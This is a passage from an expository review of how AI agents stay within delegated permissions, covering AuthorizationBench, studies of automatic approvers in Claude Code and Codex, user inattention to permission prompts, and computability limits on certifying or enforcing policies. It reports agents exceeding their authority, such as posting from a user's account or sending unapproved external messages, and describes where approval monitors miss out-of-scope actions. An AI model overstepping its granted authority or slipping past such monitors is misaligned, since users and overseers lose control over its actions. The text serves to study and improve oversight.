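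*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes grants with conditions that software rechecks at each action. For example, an employee could let an agent read their mailbox only while it operates inside the company's network, or let it edit proposals but not budgets. If the agent passes part of its work to another agent, the second agent's scope must be narrower. Many current systems instead use tokens whose contents are fixed at issue and can't adapt when circumstances change. The paper borrows its idea of delegation from contract law, where one party transfers a duty to another. That idea fits Alice's errand only loosely, since she owes Dana no contractual duty, but the conditions would be useful whatever their legal basis.

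Asking again costs attention. Suppose the assistant is about to act under a standing approval, and there is a probability q that the action exceeds what Alice allowed. Let h be the harm if it does, and a the cost of interrupting her. If she always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when

qh > a

Suppose one in 200 text messages to Bob goes too far, and a message that does is 100 times as bad as an interruption. Then qh is half an interruption, so the assistant should not ask. If one in ten messages with a new attachment goes too far, qh is ten interruptions, so it should ask. These numbers are invented, but they show why a monitor should ask when something important changes, such as the recipient, the attachment or the kind of commitment. Asking about every call would waste Alice's attention on messages that are almost certainly fine. She will also sometimes answer wrongly, which makes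 each question less valuable.

One approval can also cover several calls. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* argues that a new call needs no new approval if it stays within the scope of a decision the user has already approved. If Alice approves telling all forty guests about the new start time, the assistant should not ask forty times. The survey also suggests authorising limited exploration first and requesting any expansion separately. Alice's assistant could read Dana's email and the booking file under the first approval, then ask for permission to tell Dana the deposit once it knows exactly what it would send.

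For Bob, Alice might combine these methods. Until the day of the party, her assistant may send him up to five messages a day about the party's time and place, without attachments, and must ask her about anything else. A monitor can check the date, the recipient, the attachments and the count. It can't verify that a message is only about the time and place, because the assistant could type the account number into the text. Alice would have to read every message to rule that out, or let a model check them for her.

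## How well agents and people judge the limits of a permission

Having a model check the messages helps only if it can tell which ones exceed what Alice allowed, and if Alice reads them herself, she has to pay attention. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly in 2026, and both do worse than one might hope. But the results depend on who decided what the limits were, and in several of the tests nobody had told the agent what they were.

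### AuthorizationBench

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* introduces AuthorizationBench, a set of tasks that test whether agents stay within what a user has authorised, whether or not anyone suffers harm. Each task has an authorisation contract with three parts:

𝒜 = (I, C, O)

I is the user's instruction, C lists outcomes that count as completing it, and O lists some actions that the user has not authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Reporting the correct fix satisfies C. Posting a reply from the user's account is in O, because the user only let the agent consult the forum. If an agent posts some of the user's code and then reports the fix, the benchmark records both that it completed the task and that it exceeded its authority. O contains only some of the calls outside G(q), the set that the user has authorised,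 so the benchmark can miss other unauthorised calls.

The researchers started with 44 documented cases from forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They made another 242 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent to overstep. Most of the pressures are ordinary, such as an expired instruction still in the agent's memory, or a shortcut that takes fewer steps than the permitted route. In 118 of the 286 tasks the pressure is malicious, such as a planted command or a forged approval. The test environment never blocks the actions in O, and the agent can always finish the task without them.

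GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, the programs that run the agent loop. This gave 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. A language model judged the runs, and a human who labelled 100 of them agreed with 97 of the judge's verdicts on authorisation.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Configurations that completed more tasks did not overstep more or less often. With extra reasoning, the overall rate barely changed, from 19.3% to 19.1%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

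The researchers also compared 91 pairs of matched tasks in which the forbidden action caused direct harm in one version and none in the other. Agents took it in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it was harmless, a difference that could be due to chance. In 87 other pairs, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure, possibly because developers train models to resist planted commands. An old instruction from the user is harder to recognise as a problem because it came from the user.

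The overall rate does not support the paper's inference that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one, because every task in the study puts the agent under some pressure to overstep. *SNARE* (2026), which searches for situations that provoke coding agents into unauthorised actions, reports a similar rate of 19.51%. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because each rate depends on how the researchers chose their tasks.

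In the 44 original cases, the source supported the claim that the agent had gone too far. GLM 5.3 then wrote the contracts, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked them against the sources. Models also wrote the variations after people had approved the plans for them. Two annotators reviewed 35 of the 286 tasks and judged nearly all 35 well designed. Among other things, they checked that each contract matched its source, which is easier than working out the instruction's limits from scratch.

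### Whether asking first helps

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of runs where they did not consult the user. The odds of exceeding their authority were about 40% lower when agents consulted the user, after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task.

This is an association, because the agents chose when to ask. A model that happens to act cautiously in one run may both ask more questions and overstep less, even if the answers make no difference. The tasks also differ in ways the adjustment does not cover.

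In 313 runs the agent both asked a question and exceeded its authority, but in 214 of them it asked only after the first violation. If those 214 runs are counted as not asking, the violation rate is 4.9% with a question beforehand and 25.2% without one. That comparison is biased in favour of asking, because an agent that exceeds its authority at its first step has no chance to ask beforehand.

The simulated user makes asking look better than it might be in practice. It always answers the agent, refuses every proposed action in O, and never gets tired or changes its mind. A proper test would randomly assign some agents to ask and others not to, with real people answering.

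Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in several coding products. It took unauthorised actions in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in up to 27.7% in the others. But the products also differ in other ways, so asking may not be the reason for the gap. OpenHands did not have the same advantage in AuthorizationBench, where its rate was 18.1%, against 19.7% and 19.6% for the other two harnesses.

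### Narrow requests, missing history and mixed requests

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well models keep to what a user has authorised. They created 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in one clause. In one version, the sender claims that the user's assistant already has authority to reply. In the other, the sender says only that an automated reply would be fine. The user either asks for a summary, which does not authorise a reply, or asks the assistant to read the mail and confirm receipt, which does.

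The models were Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, and SecAlign 70B, a version of it with extra training to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each sent a reply.

| Model | User's request | No claim of authority | Claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Summarise | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign 70B | Summarise | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Reply | 97.3% | 97.7% |
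| SecAlign 70B | Reply | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim added only three or four percentage points, so most of the unauthorised replies had little to do with deception. The models replied because someone had invited a reply, even though the user had asked only for a summary. SecAlign did worse than the model it came from. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have taught it to ignore the usual forms of injection without teaching it to consider what the user had delegated. Both models are now old, so the difference between them is more informative than their individual rates.

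A second experiment used newer models and 300 conversations in which the user lets the agent handle certain requests from a named person. That person asks for something outside the delegation, either as their first request or after one to ten legitimate ones. When legitimate requests came first, the share of conversations in which the agent complied with the unauthorized request fell from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. The agents still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests.

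Earlier requests evidently help an agent work out what a vague delegation means, but they are only a rough guide because a legitimate request may be the first of its kind. For example, Alice might let her assistant help Bob with a party, and his first ten questions might all be about the time. A question about parking would be new, but hardly outside what she allowed.

In the third experiment, a colleague made two requests of the agent in one email thread. The user had authorised the first, such as creating a ticket in an internal system, but had not approved the second, which was to send a message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. In these cases, the agents in effect treated permission for the first request as covering the second. When the user added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell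 to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

Stating the limit has a similar effect on coding agents. Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code matching tasks with and without an explicit statement of what the user consented to. It overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. They note that a benchmark that includes the limits in its prompts mainly tests whether an agent can follow written rules, whereas users often leave the agent to infer the limits.

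Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied how clearly an instruction identified the action, its target and its possible consequences. A vague instruction might ask the agent to delete "the old one" when several files fit the description. Across the five combinations of model and product, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Cues that a mistake would affect a shared or live system barely reduced the agents' willingness to act. The researchers had written the correct target and scope for each task by hand, so the agents were often guessing at an answer found only in the test's files.

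### What people approve

Phone makers had to decide how to ask for permission long before AI agents existed. Android once listed an app's permissions when the user installed it. Phones now mostly prompt the user when an app first needs something, such as location, and the answer also covers later uses. Someone who shares their location with a map app during a journey may not want the app to check it at night, but the phone applies the same answer to both.

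Research on Android permissions, including work by Felt, Wijesekera and their colleagues, found that people paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them. Their preferences also depended on context. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Let the Agent Do It?* and note that requests from coding agents are harder for users to judge. A phone app asks for one of a few familiar resources, whereas an agent may propose a command the user has never seen, in a task whose other steps they have not followed.

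Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants said they consider an action's risk and scope, whether it fits the task, and where the agent is running. Time pressure and trust affect how closely they look. The researchers warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approval of each action or review by a model, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

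Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. Neither figure proves carelessness, since a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine. Users do push back elsewhere, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so this rate is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

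A controlled study gives better evidence of inattention. An outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model reviews the commands, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

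Anthropic sells the product and used the study to justify changing its default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual, but knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these factors.

Inattention changes when an assistant should interrupt Alice. The earlier condition for asking, that the expected harm qh exceeds the cost a of an interruption, assumed that she always answers correctly. If she catches only a fraction r of the actions she would want to stop, the condition becomes

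rqh > a

In the earlier example, qh was equal to ten interruptions for messages with a new attachment. With r = 0.136, asking prevents harm equal to 1.36 interruptions, so it is just worthwhile. With r = 0.05, it prevents harm equal to only half an interruption, so the assistant should not ask. Alice would probably look more carefully at a file containing her own account number than a paid tester would at a stranger's code. Still, each unnecessary question makes later questions less useful when they are needed.

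### Predicting the user's answer

If people answer permission requests badly when interrupted, software could predict their answers instead. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, showed 205 people situations in which an assistant might share their data. A model that combined each person's earlier decisions with those of similar people predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when it left out its less confident predictions. Accuracy was 66.9% when the model had no history for the person, and adding history from one to four requests improved this by 10.8%.

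Participants were fairly consistent within a context and often agreed with each other, which suggests that a model could predict their decisions. But they sometimes granted too much access or too little, and a model that copies their decisions will copy those mistakes. The study asked about sharing data in imagined situations, so people's answers may not predict how they would judge an agent making a payment or deleting a file.

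### How automatic approvers err

Automatic approval is now common. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by 12 November. Codex has a similar feature, in which a separate agent reviews actions that would go outside the Codex sandbox.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the errors of an earlier version of its automatic approver. The approver reads the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions that had gone too far. The quick first check alone missed 6.6% of those 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The second check, which reasons before it answers, removed most of the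 false alarms but let more bad actions through.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger of a step but mistook a related request for the user's consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not mentioned overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the instructions to prevent this but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

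OpenAI's figures look similar. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), the approver allowed 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent did too much. The researchers measured the first figure on actions that users had approved, which is a reasonable test of whether the feature gets in people's way. But if tired users approve nearly everything, agreeing with them does not show that the approvals were right. Trębacz and colleagues list reviewer fatigue among their reasons for building the feature.

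Yang and colleagues found much higher error rates, because they tested actions that broke a limit but were not necessarily dangerous. When they replayed actions that the agents had proposed under the original requests, the approvers allowed most of those outside the permitted scope. The researchers then stated the scope in a sentence or so added to each request, and replayed the same actions.

| Approver | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Out-of-scope actions approved: scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Authorised actions blocked: scope stated |
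|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The samples are small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, 84 for Codex and 35 for Qwen Code. Even so, stating the scope had a large effect and reduced both kinds of error. Stronger models did not help in the same way. Replacing Claude Code's approver with Claude Opus 5.5 cut the misses from ten to one, but only because the new model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

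Codex's remaining errors show that an approver can identify a limit and still let the agent cross it. When the scope was stated, Codex rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as having low authorisation. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated as high risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. In practice, Codex was applying a definition of security based on harm, while the researchers scored it on whether the actions were authorised.

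An approver also needs information about what a command will affect. If the user allows the agent to cancel only the user's own jobs, and the command identifies a job by number, the approver needs information about who owns that job. Yang and colleagues tested several models with a common procedure. Approvers given the rule but not the results of earlier tool calls missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations. Adding those results cut the misses to 4%. Anthropic deliberately withholds such results from its approver because an attacker may have written part of them. This protects against injection but makes it harder to check what a command will affect.

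### Missing rules and real disagreement

These experiments suggest that agents can usually respect a limit once someone states it. When Yang and colleagues reran complete tasks with the scope stated in the request, the three agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But in most of the earlier violations, the agents had broken rules that nobody had stated, such as rules about whose old files they could delete.

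*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether people agree on the limits of a permission when nobody has stated them. Three computer-science students decided, for each of 156 short scenarios, whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three chose the same response in 79 scenarios, two agreed in 70, and all three differed in the other seven. Two students picked at random therefore agreed about 66% of the time.

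Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the labels were assigned at random, so α is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. α was 0.437 for the four responses and 0.543 for the simpler question of whether to act at all. Both values are low for labels that researchers might use to mark an agent right or wrong. Even an agent that always gave the most popular answer would disagree with an individual annotator in about 18% of scenarios on average.

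The disagreement was especially clear on scope. In each of 12 pairs of scenarios, the agent proposes the same action in both, but the user has requested it in only one. For example, the agent might move a meeting after the user says "move Project Sync to 3 PM", or after the user asks only to be told about calendar conflicts. Without the request, the share of annotators' votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, and most annotators still favoured acting in eight of the 12 cases. The ten models that Pochampally tested chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often without the request than with it. By this measure, models that overstep in AuthorizationBench are more careful about scope than people are.

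Part of the explanation is that models judge an action differently when they have to carry out the task. Every model in Pochampally's study stopped to ask less often when it had tools than when it judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests are not identical, because the tasks with tools did not show the model the proposed action, but the results suggest that an agent may be able to recognise a limit and still fail to stop at it.

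Three students are also a small group, and none of them had given the instructions they were judging. They had to imagine what an unnamed user would want, so a real user might still have had a definite answer where they disagreed. The usefulness of personal history in the study by Wu and colleagues suggests that many limits are fairly stable for each person but vary between people. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also found that 289 American adults wanted to hand over much more to AI in some areas of life than in others, and that those who trusted AI more wanted to hand over more.

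Even the principal may not have decided the limits of a permission in advance. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students who used a general-purpose agent mostly rated its results as successful, but some regretted that it had acted without asking. This regret was strongest for email, where even students who had requested a message expected to approve the final step separately. They had never mentioned this limit and may have noticed it only when the agent crossed it.

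High agreement in other benchmarks does not contradict this, because those checks usually start from a limit someone has already written down. The human and the model judging AuthorizationBench agreed on 97% of authorisation verdicts, but they were deciding whether an agent had taken an action on a given list. One of their three disagreements was about the limit itself. The user had asked the agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human thought this went beyond the request, while the model considered the extra details part of the context.

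## What can be certified or enforced

Suppose Alice removes all doubt about one limit by giving her assistant an exact rule: never send her account number to anyone. Before she starts using the assistant, its developer would like to certify that it will always obey. A common argument holds that this is impossible, because securing an agent is at least as hard as securing an arbitrary program:

1. An agent that can write and run code can do anything a program can.
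2. For any non-trivial question about what programs do, no procedure gives the right answer for every program.
3. Therefore no procedure can determine whether an agent is secure.

The argument fits Codex, which can run commands. It would also fit Alice's assistant if she gave it a tool for running code.

The second step is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends on what a program does rather than how it is written. For example, it applies to whether a program ever sends the account number, but not to whether the program's text contains the word "send", which a simple search can settle. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies the theorem to an agent's goal must first show that the goal meets these conditions.

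The theorem rests on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a tester D could always determine this correctly. Then we could write a program G that takes the code of any program and runs D to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If D outputs yes, G runs forever, and if D outputs no, G stops. When G is given its own code, D's output about G is wrong either way, so D can't exist.

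Suppose a certifier could always tell whether a program will send the account number. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, one could give the certifier a new program that runs M on w without sending anything, and then sends the number. The new program breaks Alice's rule exactly when M stops, so the certifier would solve the halting problem.

### Whether agents are as unpredictable as programs

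In *SoK*, a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) claim that predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action on an arbitrary input is mathematically equivalent to the halting problem. Their proof uses a hypothetical agent instructed to ignore everything else, simulate a machine M on an input w, and delete the system's files if and only if M halts.

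The proof needs an agent that can simulate any machine for as long as necessary without a mistake. A language model cannot do this alone, because it can take in only a limited amount of text and chooses its output partly at random. The survey asserts that agents with external memory and tools are Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation), but the work it cites is a study of attacks on language models. The assertion is easier to defend for an agent that runs code, because an ordinary program can do the simulation.

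Even for such agents, "equivalent" is too strong. The proof shows that no single method can predict every agent correctly, but it doesn't rule out correct predictions about particular agents. For example, we can tell without solving the halting problem that an agent whose only tool is a calculator will never delete a file.

The survey extends the argument to systems that judge each action in its context. A harmless action, such as listing the files in a folder, may prepare for a harmful one, such as deleting them. Shi and colleagues conclude that judging the listing requires predicting everything the agent will do afterwards. But a monitor can allow the listing and deny the deletion if the agent later proposes it.

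They also apply Rice's theorem to detecting prompt injection, which they describe as deciding whether an input makes the agent depart from its intended behaviour. The theorem doesn't directly apply, because it is about deciding which programs have a given property, whereas here the model stays the same and only its input changes. Questions about the inputs of one fixed program can still be undecidable if that program can run any other program. The more immediate obstacle is that nobody has defined the intended behaviour.

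### Whether a permission can spread

Questions about permissions can be undecidable even when no programs are involved. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or process and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that user or process has over that object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. For example, one command lets a file's owner give another user the right to read it.

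In this model, a right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. Sharing a file counts as a leak, so many leaks are intentional. Alice would want to know whether, after she shares her booking file with Dana, some sequence of commands could let a stranger read it. For the question to be meaningful, she has to leave herself and anyone else she trusts out of the table, because the owner can always share the file with the stranger directly.

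Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can leak. The commands contain no loops, but together they can simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row of the table represents one square of the tape, and the rights in it record the symbol on that square. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another row. The machine's final state is also represented by a right, so that right leaks exactly when the machine stops.

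Under some restrictions, a procedure can always answer the question. One is to limit each command to a single operation, which works partly because no command can then create a row and fill it with rights. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the 1976 paper's proof of how much computation this case needs. Another restriction is to stop commands from creating anything, though finding the answer then probably takes exponential time. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system, also in 1976, for which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size.

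Harrison and colleagues did not want their undecidability result to discourage people who verify operating systems. It meant only that those people had to work on individual or restricted cases. The same advice applies to an agent that can start other agents and pass its permissions on to them. The general case is undecidable because new holders of rights can be created, and a developer can prevent this by fixing the number of agents in advance.

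### Violations that show and compliance that does not

Rice's theorem rules out a certifier that always reaches a verdict. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks what remains possible if the certifier has no time limit. In the paper's setting, an AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. A machine must be able to check the evidence for every verdict in finite time.

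One of the programs checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that isn't, it opens a safe, which is the forbidden action. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists, so the program avoids the forbidden action exactly if the conjecture is true. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program would therefore pass any practical test, but nobody has proved that it will never open the safe.

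AI may settle this case. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, in which each of the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A proof of the full conjecture would show that the Goldbach program is safe, but any given certifier would still fail to certify some other safe programs.

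Pérez-Acle calls a class of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the class and never accepts one outside it. The procedure may run forever on the others. For a prohibition, such as never opening the safe, violations are confirmable but compliance is not. To confirm a violation, the gatekeeper runs the program and waits. If the safe opens, the number of steps it took is evidence anyone can check. But a program that has behaved well for a million steps may open the safe on the next one, and a procedure that could confirm every safe program could also confirm every case of a machine that never stops, which is impossible.

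Confidentiality is harder to certify or enforce. It is defined here as a form of noninterference, which requires a program to publish the same output whatever the secret is. Suppose a program publishes "done" immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and publishes "done" only if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program publishes nothing when the secret is 1, which violates the rule. But a gatekeeper who watches both runs can never tell whether the second will never publish or is only slow. Some leaks are easy to confirm, such as when the two runs publish different first words, but no procedure can confirm every leak or recognize every program that keeps the secret.

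The same is true of a duty, such as eventually answering every customer. Answering today's customer does not prove that tomorrow's will get an answer, and no finite wait proves that an answer will never come.

| Rule | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
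| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but it can take about T steps |

More rules or better evidence cannot enable a checker to approve every program that obeys a prohibition, such as never opening a certain safe, without also approving some that break it. For any checker that never approves a violating program, there is a program that searches for the checker's approval of itself and opens the safe if it finds it. The checker can't approve this program, because the program would then find the approval and open the safe. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays closed, so the program obeys the prohibition without being approved. This program is longer than the checker by only a fixed amount.

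### Time limits and partial lists

A time limit makes all these questions decidable. The gatekeeper can find out whether a program will open the safe within an hour by running it for an hour in a sandbox with a fake safe. But a gatekeeper that is always right cannot be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so any verdict on that program that arrives well before the hour is up will be wrong. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers on programs written to defeat them, and the only one that was always right ran every program to the time limit.

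Assuming that the machine has finite memory helps just as little. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without opening the safe, it has begun to repeat itself and will never open it. For a machine with only 100 bits, the gatekeeper might have to wait about 10³⁰ steps to find out.

Such awkward programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of those that Pérez-Acle could classify were unsafe. A 128-step test caught all the unsafe programs, but an eight-step test missed 30% of those that were 24 instructions long. These rates don't indicate what happens under attack, because an attacker who can influence the code an agent writes has no reason to choose it at random.

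A gatekeeper can also be useful without classifying every program correctly. Let O be the set of programs it must admit, P the set it may admit, and A the set it does admit. It needs only

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can admit every program an agent needs and refuse every harmful one if and only if some decidable set A contains all the needed programs and no harmful ones. Suppose an agent needs to write programs only to add up the costs of Alice's party, in a language where programs can reach the network only through a few named commands. The gatekeeper can admit programs that contain none of those commands and refuse all others. It will refuse many harmless programs, but none that Alice needs.

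The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs that it can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the policy, and the recipient only has to check the proof. Both methods reject some safe programs, and a crude list of permitted programs can reject many. Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine of a few very small sizes. A list that admitted only machines with no forbidden action anywhere covered 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

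A valid proof can also prove the wrong thing. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One term in the statement could not fall below zero, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied it for every even number from 6 upwards. All six proof checkers accepted the proof. Similarly, a proof that a program obeys a policy is useless if the policy is not what Alice meant.

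### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

A monitor can enforce a rule without first determining whether a program will break it. It can let the Goldbach program search indefinitely and deny the call that opens the safe, if the program ever makes it. The safe stays closed whether or not the conjecture is true.

A monitor at the tool calls receives each action, with its arguments, before the tool runs, so it doesn't have to predict the action from the program's code. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) claims that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. This is true of monitors that have to make that prediction.

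Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch the steps of a run and stop the run before a violation. The policy must judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can make it acceptable. Every violation must also show after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Let P be the set of permitted runs, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a run σ. Then P is a safety property if

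σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ

The rule against sending a message after reading a file is a safety property, because the violation happens at the moment of sending. According to Basin (2012), access rules that depend on a system's history are also safety properties. Noninterference is not a safety property, because it is defined by comparing runs. A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, as Dongol's fence does.

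Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose a rule says that nobody may have to wait more than ten seconds for a shared file. A monitor can detect a violation as soon as the ten seconds have passed, but it can't stop time to prevent one. If the limit is ten program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the eleventh. The person waiting may still not get the file, so even perfect enforcement can fail to achieve the rule's purpose.

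### Three policies for a payments assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, published in July, applies this theory to agents whose actions cannot be undone. The example is an assistant that can send email and transfer money under three policies:

- **P1:** It never emails personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
- **P2:** It never transfers more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day.
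- **P3:** After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.

Ray uses "gate" for a monitor that decides on each action before it takes effect. To enforce a policy, a gate must never let a violation through and must never block or change an action in a run that complies. Without the second requirement, a gate that blocked everything would count as enforcing any prohibition.

P3 needs one bit of memory, which records whether the user has revoked access. P2 needs a counter for each recipient and day. If recipient k has already received s(k, d) on day d, the gate allows another payment of v when

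s(k, d) + v ≤ c

where c is the limit. With a limit of £200, a caterer who has received £120 today can receive another £80 but not another £90. The date has to come from a trusted clock, or an attacker could reset the counter by changing it. The limit also applies to each recipient separately, so an assistant that pays ten people can still spend £2,000 in a day.

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) uses almost the same kind of limit to argue the opposite. It gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of a property that no analysis can decide for arbitrary programs. That is correct, because the analysis would have to determine whether a program will ever try to exceed the limit. The gate only has to check whether the current payment would exceed it, which takes one addition and one comparison.

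Ray proves that a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can determine from the actions so far whether the run still complies. In that case, the gate tracks the run and blocks any action that would break the policy.

If the policy is not a safety property, however, there is some forbidden run that could still turn into a permitted run after each step. If the gate blocked any of those steps, it would also block the same step in the permitted run. It therefore has to allow every step, which lets the whole forbidden run through.

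Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate has to allow a proposed payment because the assistant may still confirm it. If the confirmation never comes, the gate cannot take the money back. A different kind of monitor could hold the payment until the assistant produced the confirmation and then release both, but Ray's gate has to decide as soon as the assistant proposes the payment.

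Developers can sometimes replace such a rule with one that a gate can enforce. For example, the gate could refuse each new payment until the assistant has confirmed the previous one. This is a safety property because a violation would occur at a specific moment, when the new payment is made. The assistant might still leave one payment unconfirmed forever, but the gate would stop it from making another in the meantime.

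Undecidable questions can also arise for people who write policies. A company might want to check that a new rule could block something, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no procedure can check this for every policy in a language with two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. A procedure does exist for a more limited language that still covers P2 and P3. A gate can enforce policies in either language because it only has to process one action at a time.

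### Judging whether an email contains personal data

P1 is a safety property too, since the violation happens when the email goes out. But the gate also has to detect whether the email contains personal data. Software can easily find an account number in a standard format. It is harder to write a pattern that catches a remark about why one of Alice's guests has stopped drinking. The gate therefore needs a judge, usually a language model, which will sometimes make mistakes.

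The judge scores each email, and the gate blocks emails that score above a threshold. Let β be the share of violations that the gate misses, and α the share of harmless emails that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces β but increases α. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show that for a given amount of information, each β has a lowest possible α, whatever rule or combination of judges is used.

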